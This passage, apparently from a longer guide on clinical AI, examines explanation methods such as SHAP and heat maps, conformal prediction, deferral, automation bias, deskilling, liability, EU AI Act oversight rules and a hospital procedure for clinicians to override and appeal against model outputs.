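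SHAP replaces a patient's values with values from randomly chosen patients, then restores the real values one at a time and measures how much each one changes the average score. The change can depend on the order in which the values are restored, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

The division can be arbitrary when two inputs carry the same information. Creatinine and urea are blood tests that usually rise together when the kidneys fail. Suppose they always did so in the training data, that a quarter of patients had both raised, and that the model gives those patients a 25% risk of sepsis and everyone else 5%. The average risk is then 10%. The 74-year-old man has both raised, so SHAP has 15 percentage points to divide between the two tests. At least three formulas fit the training data equally well:

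| Formula the model learned | Credit to creatinine | Credit to urea | Risk if only urea is raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 points if creatinine is raised | +15 | 0 | 5% |
| Add 20 points if urea is raised | 0 | +15 | 25% |
| Add 10 points for each | +7.5 | +7.5 | 15% |

All three give the man 25%, but a doctor reading the first list might conclude that his urea is unimportant. The list also depends on the choice of method. One version of SHAP replaces a removed value with values from similar patients instead of random ones. That version gives urea 7.5 points even in the first formula, which never uses urea.

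The last column shows when the difference between the formulas affects care. Stomach bleeding can raise urea while creatinine stays normal, and the three formulas then give different results for the same patient.

Nor does a contribution measure cause. Dialysis would lower the man's creatinine, but it wouldn't remove 15 points of his risk of sepsis.

### Can an explanation validate one decision?

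Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to make a model trustworthy or transparent enough for decisions about individual patients. They object that an explanation can misdescribe the model, as Rudin also argues, and that even when it is accurate, the doctor still has to judge whether it makes sense for this patient, usually by intuition alone.

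A map that looks wrong is more informative than one that looks right. If the map is centred on a suspicious lump, the model may have correctly identified cancer or mistaken a harmless lump for it. A map centred on the patient's shoulder suggests a fault in the model, though the mapping method may have misplaced the highlighted patch. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues call the false impression of understanding a black box "ersatz understanding".

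Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks, reports that they can help catch a system's flaws and biases. For instance, heat maps from several hundred chest X-rays might have shown that a pneumothorax model kept responding to chest drains, even if no single map proved it.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. Chart entries have clear meanings, so if an explanation highlights a patient's glucose, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense. The doctor may also distrust a low score after learning that the model treated a worrying blood result as harmless. Doctors can report such problems, and the hospital may then find a fault that affects many patients. Cinà and colleagues also respond to the complaint that people misread explanations. They say that researchers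 misread p-values too, and that the remedy is training.

Their best point, the one about chart entries, supports using the list to check inputs, which is a narrower use than validating a decision. A list headed by "lactate 6.1" can lead a nurse to discover that the result belongs to someone else. It can't establish that the model gave lactate the right weight for this man, and the urea example shows that a result that matters can receive no credit in a list.

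### Heat maps as a warning of error

If heat maps revealed mistakes, they should look different when the model is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this with two networks trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They ran both on further NIH images and on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, depending on the network and site.

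For 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point on the Grad-CAM heat map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the better network and 38.1% for the other. When radiologists were asked to mark the same findings with a point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

The researchers then calculated how concentrated each map was on the chest, as opposed to the surrounding picture, and whether this separated correct flags from wrong ones. They compared it with a much simpler signal, the distance between the model's score and its threshold. These are the AUROCs for the better network:

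| Signal used to tell correct flags from wrong ones | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the heat map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Distance of the score from the threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The heat map was useless for detecting errors at two sites and worse than the model's confidence score at the third. Adding it to an error detector based on that score raised the detector's AUROC by at most 0.011. A radiologist can judge a map in far more detail than whether its colours lie on the chest, so an expert might still catch more errors. But the result counts against any product that treats a plausible-looking map as a sign that the prediction is safe.

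### Trials in which the advice was sometimes wrong

Experiments can test whether clinicians catch more errors with explanations. The best-known is a 2023 randomised trial that gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous difficulty in breathing. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

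Participants first worked through two cases alone, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
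| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have done nothing or may have prevented more than half of the harm. Even at the upper end of that range, clinicians would do worse than with no model. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, first author Sarah Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

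Later studies are smaller, and their results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model and 88.5% with a heat map added. The small gain from the heat map could easily be chance. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people, mostly physicians with some medical students. Of these, 88% agreed that a model should explain its diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most wrong answers of the eight kinds of explanation. But participants saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each kind, so the ranking may partly reflect which images the researchers chose.

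A language model can offer citations instead of a heat map, and a doctor can at least read them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

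The danger was a wrong answer with convincing sources. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and nobody randomised the citations, so physicians who already doubted their answer may have read the sources more generously. Relying on citations was still sensible on average, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the rest.

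Some experiments favour explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a radiology study by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations pointing to features of the particular image improved accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples did. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Study design matters a great deal, however. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants more likely to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy.

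Experience may explain part of the variation. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues found that explanations of skin diagnoses increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. But the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* concludes that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Hospitals shouldn't count on explanations to make up for a model's errors.

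### Conformal prediction

Software can report how uncertain its answer is instead of explaining the answer. Conformal prediction does this by giving a list of possible diagnoses, rather than a single one, that includes the correct diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

Suppose a clinic has a model that classifies photographs of moles, and wants the list of possible diagnoses it produces to include the true one for 90% of patients. The clinic takes 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses who were not in the training data, and notes the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and picks the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th is 25%, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25% for each new patient.

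A photograph scored as 45% melanoma, 40% harmless mole and 15% harmless wart-like growth would produce the list "melanoma or harmless mole", while one scored as 92% harmless mole would produce only "harmless mole". A longer list means more uncertainty, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that language models answering medical questions tended to be less accurate when their lists were longer.

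If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability that the model gives to his true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. The 90% chance holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce long lists.

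However, the guarantee is an average over patients and does not apply to any one of them. If 50 of 1,000 new patients have melanoma, the lists could include the true diagnosis for 880 of the other 950 patients but only 20 of the 50 with melanoma. The lists would then include the true diagnosis for 900 of the 1,000 patients, as guaranteed, but 30 patients with melanoma would get a list that omits it.

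A clinic can calibrate each diagnosis separately, so that its lists of possible diagnoses include melanoma for 90% of the patients who have it. This requires enough confirmed cases of each diagnosis. With only five aortic dissections, the highest rate the method can guarantee is 5 in 6, or 83%. The 90% is also an average across all melanomas, so the lists might still omit a rare type nearly every time.

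The reasoning also fails when new patients differ from the 99. Chapagai and colleagues found that, with cut-offs set on NIH images, one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% at NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well. A conformal cut-off from another hospital could fail in the same way, so each hospital has to set its cut-off on its own patients.

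### Handing uncertain cases to a clinician

Software can also withhold a prediction when the model's uncertainty is high and leave the decision to the clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes the trade-off, in which the model makes fewer errors but covers fewer cases.

On the Hanoi X-rays, the better network flagged 1,160 findings, and 56.6% of its flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with scores furthest above the threshold reduced the share of wrong flags to 42.1%. But the half that would have been withheld included about 170 correct flags, roughly a third of all the correct ones, and a radiologist would have to find those findings without help.

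The model also has to withhold an answer when appropriate, and language models often don't. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, researchers removed information from medical questions until human reviewers thought that declining to answer was often the right response. In one comparison with the reviewers, the model declined in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should.

Developers usually estimate the benefit of withholding a prediction by assuming that the clinician will then decide as if the model did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 US clinicians and new cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with a model. The model showed all its predictions to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong ones and displayed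 a message that it deferred to the clinician.

The researchers already knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. No real product could do this as well. The results cover only the conditions on which the model was likely to mislead:

| | Clinician alone | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
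|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients who needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level but did not reduce undertreatment. Of 100 patients who needed a treatment, 42 went without it, compared with 31 when clinicians worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions for which they could see a score. All the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the condition was present.

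Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The difference might mean people learn to interpret the message, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The study used written cases in an online survey, and clinicians may take more care with real patients. Still, a hospital that wants a model to defer uncertain cases should test how its own staff respond to the message, because a simulation is based on an assumption about how they will respond.

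### Scores for events years away

When a model flags possible sepsis or a suspicious mammogram, the clinician can at least examine the patient or the image for the condition. Some newer models predict a future event from an image in which nobody can see any sign of it.

Clairity Breast estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years from a screening mammogram alone, even if the mammogram is completely normal. Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025) reports that the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, for devices with no earlier equivalent. According to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*, the tool is not part of the radiologist's reading. Imaging Technology News reported in February 2026 that a patient at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston was the first to receive a score in ordinary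 care.

The score can already affect care. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many US doctors follow, included AI analysis of mammograms in its 2026 screening guideline. According to AuntMinnie's report of an announcement by Clairity, a woman with a five-year risk of 1.7% or more is now considered at increased risk and may be offered extra imaging or ways to reduce that risk.

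For the 56-year-old woman with a clear mammogram, a score of 1.7% means about 17 of 1,000 women like her will develop breast cancer within five years. Her radiologist can confirm that the images are hers and of good quality, but can't point to anything in them that shows whether the score is right. Her hospital would have to wait five years to check the score against outcomes in a group of similar women. Even among 1,000 women with this score, chance could produce anywhere from 9 to 25 cancers, so the count couldn't distinguish a true risk of 1.7% from 1.2% or 2.4%. Extra imaging for women with high scores would also find some cancers sooner, which could make the model look more accurate than it is.

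ArteraAI Prostate has the same problem but more history to draw on. It analyses digitised biopsy slides from men already diagnosed with prostate cancer and classifies each man's risk of the cancer spreading or killing him, for example as high, intermediate or low. The FDA authorised it on July 31, 2025 (FDA, 2025). The FDA's decision summary describes the result as an aid to physicians making decisions within professional guidelines.

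A pathologist can confirm that the slide contains cancer and grade it, and a doctor can check whether the model's category fits the grade and the other test results. If it doesn't, the slide can't settle which is right, and the outcome may take years to appear. Using old slides from men whose outcomes are known avoids this wait. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* lists nine randomised trials among the product's data sources. Some of those trials began in the 1990s, so the model's estimates may be too pessimistic for men who get newer treatments.

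The doctor should also find out which product generated the result. HIT Consultant reports that Artera sells its prostate test in the United States as a laboratory-developed test, alongside the software that the FDA authorised. In June 2026, Artera announced a further extension to cancer that has already spread, but the 2025 authorisation was for men whose cancer had not spread. The doctor can quickly check the notes to see which group the patient is in.

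## Overriding the model and appealing against it

After the bedside checks, a clinician may be convinced that a score is wrong. Suppose a 62-year-old woman walks into the emergency department with sudden, severe pain between her shoulder blades. Her pulse and blood pressure are close to normal, so the urgency model's suggested level is 4, which means she can wait. The triage nurse suspects an aortic dissection and wants a doctor to see her within ten minutes.

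The nurse can override the model by entering level 2. Overriding means acting against the model's output for one patient. This may save the woman, but it doesn't help the next patient with the same symptoms, whose nurse may not share this nurse's suspicion. To help that patient, someone with authority has to review the disputed score and find out why it was so low. An appeal is a formal request for a review of the output or of the model. If the model is at fault, the hospital or the vendor then has to correct or withdraw it. A hospital can let its nurses override the model without setting up a way to review disputed scores or correct the model.

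Even the power to override is weak if the nurse lacks time, information or protection from blame. She needs a few minutes to examine the woman, and she needs to know which inputs the model uses, because if it doesn't use the written description of the pain, she has evidence it lacks. She also takes a personal risk by overriding the model. If the pain turns out to be a pulled muscle, the record will show that she went against the software and made other patients wait, whereas accepting level 4 would leave her on record as agreeing with the software, even if the woman died.

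### How often clinicians give way

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment on automation bias in cancer screening. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

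| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted best, but even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures exaggerate the harm to expect in a clinic. The middle column includes the benefit of correct suggestions, so the gap between the columns is larger than the loss compared with working alone. Hospitals would not buy a product that is wrong 30% of the time, and radiologists might have become suspicious of one in real use. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to wrong care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, early-stage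 residents who got correct advice chose the right BI-RADS category for 44.0% of cancers but the right next step for 92.0%. Misleading advice still nearly halved early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy on cancers, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same.

Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography results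 suggest they aren't.

Clinicians can also reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. A hospital therefore can't judge its staff by how often they override the model. An override rate of 5% could mean that the model is nearly always right or that clinicians are afraid to disagree with it.

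Asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the model's output is a simple precaution. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists read each examination before they looked at the software's marks. A triage nurse could likewise enter her level before seeing the model's. She could still change it afterwards, and the hospital could then count how often nurses switch from a right level to a wrong one.

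### Whether routine use erodes skill

A clinician who has stopped practising a task without help may be unable to tell when the help is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at several Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres began using AI routinely. The study was observational, so the fall may be due to differences between the patients examined without AI before and after the change, or to something else that changed at the centres at the same time.

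Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

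| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the six got worse and three got better. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order over many months, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

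The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unassisted colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital that uses the software every day if the network failed for a night. Such a hospital could have staff do some cases without the model each month and compare the results.

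### How mock jurors judge a disagreement

Fear of a lawsuit gives clinicians another reason to defer to the model. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other the radiologist had missed a chest abnormality and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

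The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. In the others, the software had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and participants either were or weren't told its error rates. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% held the radiologist liable when the software had flagged what the radiologist missed. Participants were more lenient when the radiologist and the software had agreed, according to Penn State. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who knew the software's error rates also judged a radiologist who had disagreed with it less harshly.

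In both cases, the software was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the legal risk of overriding in general, since a radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm harms nobody and rarely gets sued. Reading a short case is also very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses. But radiologists who worry about being sued will think of these cases, and their safest response is to recall every patient the software flags, which could lead to many unnecessary scans and biopsies.

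The researchers followed this up in 2026 by presenting the brain bleed case to nearly 300 mock jurors. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, one group heard that the software had flagged the scan before the radiologist looked at it and judged it normal. The other heard that the radiologist had interpreted the scan alone first and then again with the software's result. Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who had read it twice. Nobody yet knows whether a double reading would have the same effect when the software misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). Reading first without the model may thus help the radiologist legally as well as reducing automation bias, though it takes longer.

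The finding about error rates also has a practical use. If local validation shows that only 20 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct, the hospital should keep that figure with the record of each override. Otherwise a jury may assume that an alert is nearly always right.

### Contesting a diagnosis in ten minutes

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) consider disagreement by patients rather than clinicians. They argue that a right to disagree is useless unless the patient can get the information needed to argue the point. They list 13 pieces of information under four headings, most of which would have to exist before an emergency begins.

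| What the patient can contest | Information needed | Could a nurse supply it within ten minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Types of data and their sources | Yes, if the software lists its inputs |
| Bias | Training data, who labelled it, tests for bias | Only from a sheet prepared in advance |
| Performance | Accuracy and how testers measured it, key indicators, alternative diagnoses, what would change the diagnosis | Accuracy from the same sheet, the rest only if the software displays it |
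| Division of labour | Role of the AI, role of the staff, who is responsible | Yes, in a sentence or two |

The woman with back pain gains more if the nurse can see that the model didn't use her description of the pain than if someone tells her who labelled the training data. She won't use the ten minutes to ask about labelling, but she or her family may want the full list a week later, when they ask why she had to wait. Ploug and Holm expect few patients to ask for it. They would still require staff to tell every patient whose care involved AI advice, and hospitals and makers to have the information ready.

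They also argue that their list does not reduce the model's accuracy, because nobody has to be able to follow the model's calculation. This is true of 12 of the 13 items. The exception is the item that lists the key indicators behind the diagnosis, since explanation methods can divide the credit between two related blood tests in several equally valid ways. A patient who uses those indicators to contest a diagnosis may be disputing how the explanation method divided the credit rather than how the model produced the diagnosis.

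In a later talk, Holm (2024) adds a right to a second opinion and a right to refuse AI involvement. Refusing AI is easy at triage if the department still trains nurses to work without the model, because the nurse can assign the level herself.

A hospital could also require a second opinion whenever the doctor and the model disagree. If the doctor has only ten minutes, the second opinion has to come from a senior colleague already in the department, and a small hospital may have none at night. The colleague should hear the symptoms before the score, or the same wrong output may sway both opinions. The patient shouldn't lose her place in the queue while the two confer.

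Breast screening has the most settled way of handling disagreement. In programs where two radiologists read each mammogram, a third radiologist or a small group arbitrates if only one of the two wants to recall the woman. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists replacing one of the two radiologists as one use of AI. An arbitrator would then settle disagreements between the remaining radiologist and the software. Nobody would have to claim that the model is faulty to get a third reading, and the woman can safely wait a few days for it.

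Arbitration cannot catch a cancer that the radiologist and the software both miss. Arbitrators may also side with the human reader too readily, because a colleague can explain a suspicion, while the software's alerts often come without an explanation. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists rejected about half of the software's alerts, and nobody yet knew how many of the women concerned had cancer. A service that introduces arbitration should follow up the women whose alerts the arbitrators reject.

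Although an emergency department can't convene a panel in ten minutes, it can adopt the rule behind arbitration and treat any disagreement as enough reason to reassess the patient.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of human oversight

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between makers and hospitals, though neither part applies yet.

Makers have to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

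- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

This guarantees at least that the software will allow a clinician to override it. The provision on automation bias is weaker, because a maker could probably meet most of it with a warning in the manual, and nothing in the mammography experiment suggests that a warning would have been enough. Article 14 requires two people to confirm an output only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, so it doesn't require a second person to confirm a model's finding that a mole is harmless.

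The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. This duty to suspend use is close to a power to withdraw the model, but it belongs to the hospital, and Article 26 gives a nurse no right to make the hospital act on it.

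Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for cancer screening, because a woman whose interval cancer is diagnosed two years after an all-clear can't have her score reviewed if the hospital has deleted it. A screening service should keep its logs for at least the full interval between screenings plus the time it takes to trace late cancers.

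A hospital that disciplines a nurse for a reasonable override has arguably not given her the "authority" that Article 26 requires, but the article doesn't expressly forbid such discipline or set a minimum time for examining a patient. In the United States, where the Act doesn't govern hospitals, a nurse would need state law, a union contract or the hospital's own policy to protect her. A useful clause would forbid disciplining a nurse for an override she made in good faith and recorded, forbid managers to set targets for how often staff agree with the model, and let nurses raise a patient's urgency without asking permission.

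### Who can demand an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The hospital has to provide the explanation, not the system's maker. The right applies only if the decision relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

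A patient whom a triage model ranked too low can probably demand an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage. Software that reads mammograms or skin photographs is high-risk only because it is a medical device under Annex I, so a woman whose mammogram it wrongly scored as low-risk can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

The boundary produces odd results in breast screening. In a European Commission example, a system that public authorities use to invite people to screening falls under Annex III if it also assesses their eligibility. A woman could therefore have a right to an explanation if software found her ineligible for a mammogram, but not if it misread her mammogram.

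It is less clear whether patients have a right to an explanation when triage software is also a medical device. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this overlap but can be read in two ways. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes a passage that classifies such software as high-risk under the medical device route and Annex I. On a narrow reading, Annex III would then no longer cover the software, and patients would lose the right to an explanation. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) interprets the draft as applying both routes at once, so patients would keep the right. The second reading fits the wording of Article 86 better, since emergency triage is "listed in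 Annex III" whether or not the product is also a device. But the guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind a court even in final form.

A maker can also argue that its system is exempt from the high-risk category, and AlgoSoc warns that patients would then lose the right to an explanation too. Triage software that profiles individual patients can't use the exemption, so its patients are less likely to lose that right.

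Even a patient covered by Article 86 gets only an explanation. The article doesn't oblige the hospital to review the score, change the decision or correct the model. Ploug and Holm point to the right to contest automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but that right may not help when a nurse made the final decision and used the model's score only as advice.

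### A procedure for disagreements

A hospital can set up all three powers itself, without waiting for the law. The procedure has to be quick at the bedside and leave the slower work for later:

1. Where the software allows it, the clinician enters a judgement before seeing the model's output.
2. If the two disagree, staff take the safer action first.
3. The clinician records the disagreement and picks a reason from a short list, with room for a comment. The software adds the score, the time and the model version.
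4. A named person reviews the case within a set time, for example the senior doctor on duty within four hours for a sepsis alert, or the lead radiologist within a week for a mammogram.
5. The reviewer sends the case to the team that audits the model. That team adds the outcome once it is known and tells the clinician what it found.
6. If a fault recurs, or a single case is serious enough, any member of staff can appeal to a committee with the power to change the threshold, exclude a group of patients or suspend the model. The committee has to answer by a fixed date.

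The safer action depends on the decision. At triage, it is usually to assign the more urgent of the two levels, so the woman with back pain goes to level 2 at once. For a sepsis alert, it is to examine the patient again and perhaps order blood tests, because giving antibiotics to everyone the model flags would harm some patients and help few. For a mole or a mammogram, it is to wait for another person to look before giving the all-clear.

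Choosing the more urgent level also lengthens the urgent queue, so someone who is really ill may wait longer. Suppose 100 patients arrive in a day, the nurse and the model disagree about 20, and the model rates ten of these as more urgent than the nurse does. If the model's level always stands, ten more people join the urgent queue. A nurse should therefore be free to raise a level immediately, and to lower the model's level once she has examined the patient.

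Staff also need a way to record that a patient is sicker than the score suggests when no alert has appeared. If they can respond only to alerts, the hospital will collect records of false alarms but not of the cases the model missed.

The manager who bought the model shouldn't review the appeal, because they have a reason to defend the model. The reviewer should first decide whether the patient needs anything now, and only then whether the disputed result came from a bad reading, a patient the model wasn't suited to, the threshold or the model itself.

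### One hundred alerts and sixty dismissals

In a hypothetical hospital, a sepsis model produces 100 alerts, 20 of them for patients who have sepsis. Clinicians dismiss 60 of the alerts, including 5 of the true ones.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Dismissed | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The clinicians were right about 55 of the 60 alerts they dismissed, or 92%. A clinician who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 80% of the time but would treat nobody. The clinicians' dismissal rates, 69% for false alarms and 25% for true cases, are more informative. They were clearly using real information, because 60 random dismissals would have included about 12 patients with sepsis, and theirs included 5.

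If a model with a sensitivity of 80% flags 20 of 25 patients with sepsis, and staff respond to the alerts for only 15 of those 20, the model and staff together catch 60% of the cases, but a hospital that measures only the model will report 80%.

The five may also be missing from the hospital's figures. An audit that applies Sepsis-3 to stored charts usually treats orders for cultures and antibiotics as the sign of suspected infection. If the clinicians dismissed the alerts and never ordered either, the audit will count all five as false alarms. Every dismissal will look correct, and the model's PPV will appear to be 15% instead of 20%. The hospital can find the five only if a doctor reads the charts of patients whose alerts were dismissed.

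At five minutes each, reading all 60 takes five hours. A random sample of 20 would take less than two hours, but it would miss all five septic patients about 12% of the time. Reading all 60 is worth the extra time, at least until the hospital knows which kinds of dismissal are risky. The recorded reasons help with this:

| Reason for dismissing the alert | Alerts | Had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| A reading was wrong, and the score fell after a recheck | 12 | 0 |
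| Long-term abnormal results, such as kidney tests in a dialysis patient | 22 | 1 |
| Another illness explained the signs | 16 | 1 |
| The patient looked well | 10 | 3 |

Three of the ten patients who "looked well" had sepsis, compared with two of the other 50. Ten patients are too few to prove much, but the hospital could reasonably, without changing the model, require a second set of vital signs within the hour before anyone dismisses an alert because the patient looks well.

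The 22 dismissals for long-term abnormal results are grounds for an appeal against the model. They include 21 of the 80 false alarms and probably share a cause that the vendor could correct. But the committee shouldn't simply mute alerts for dialysis patients. One of the 22 dismissed alerts was for a patient who did have sepsis, and some of the 15 septic patients whose alerts staff acted on may also have been on dialysis. The committee needs to find out how many were before it decides.

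## Measuring benefit, watching for decline and switching off

The committee that hears the appeal about dialysis patients can correct a fault in the sepsis model and still not know whether the model helps anyone. An alert helps a patient only if it tells staff something new, arrives early enough and leads to a treatment that works, and accuracy figures measure none of these things.

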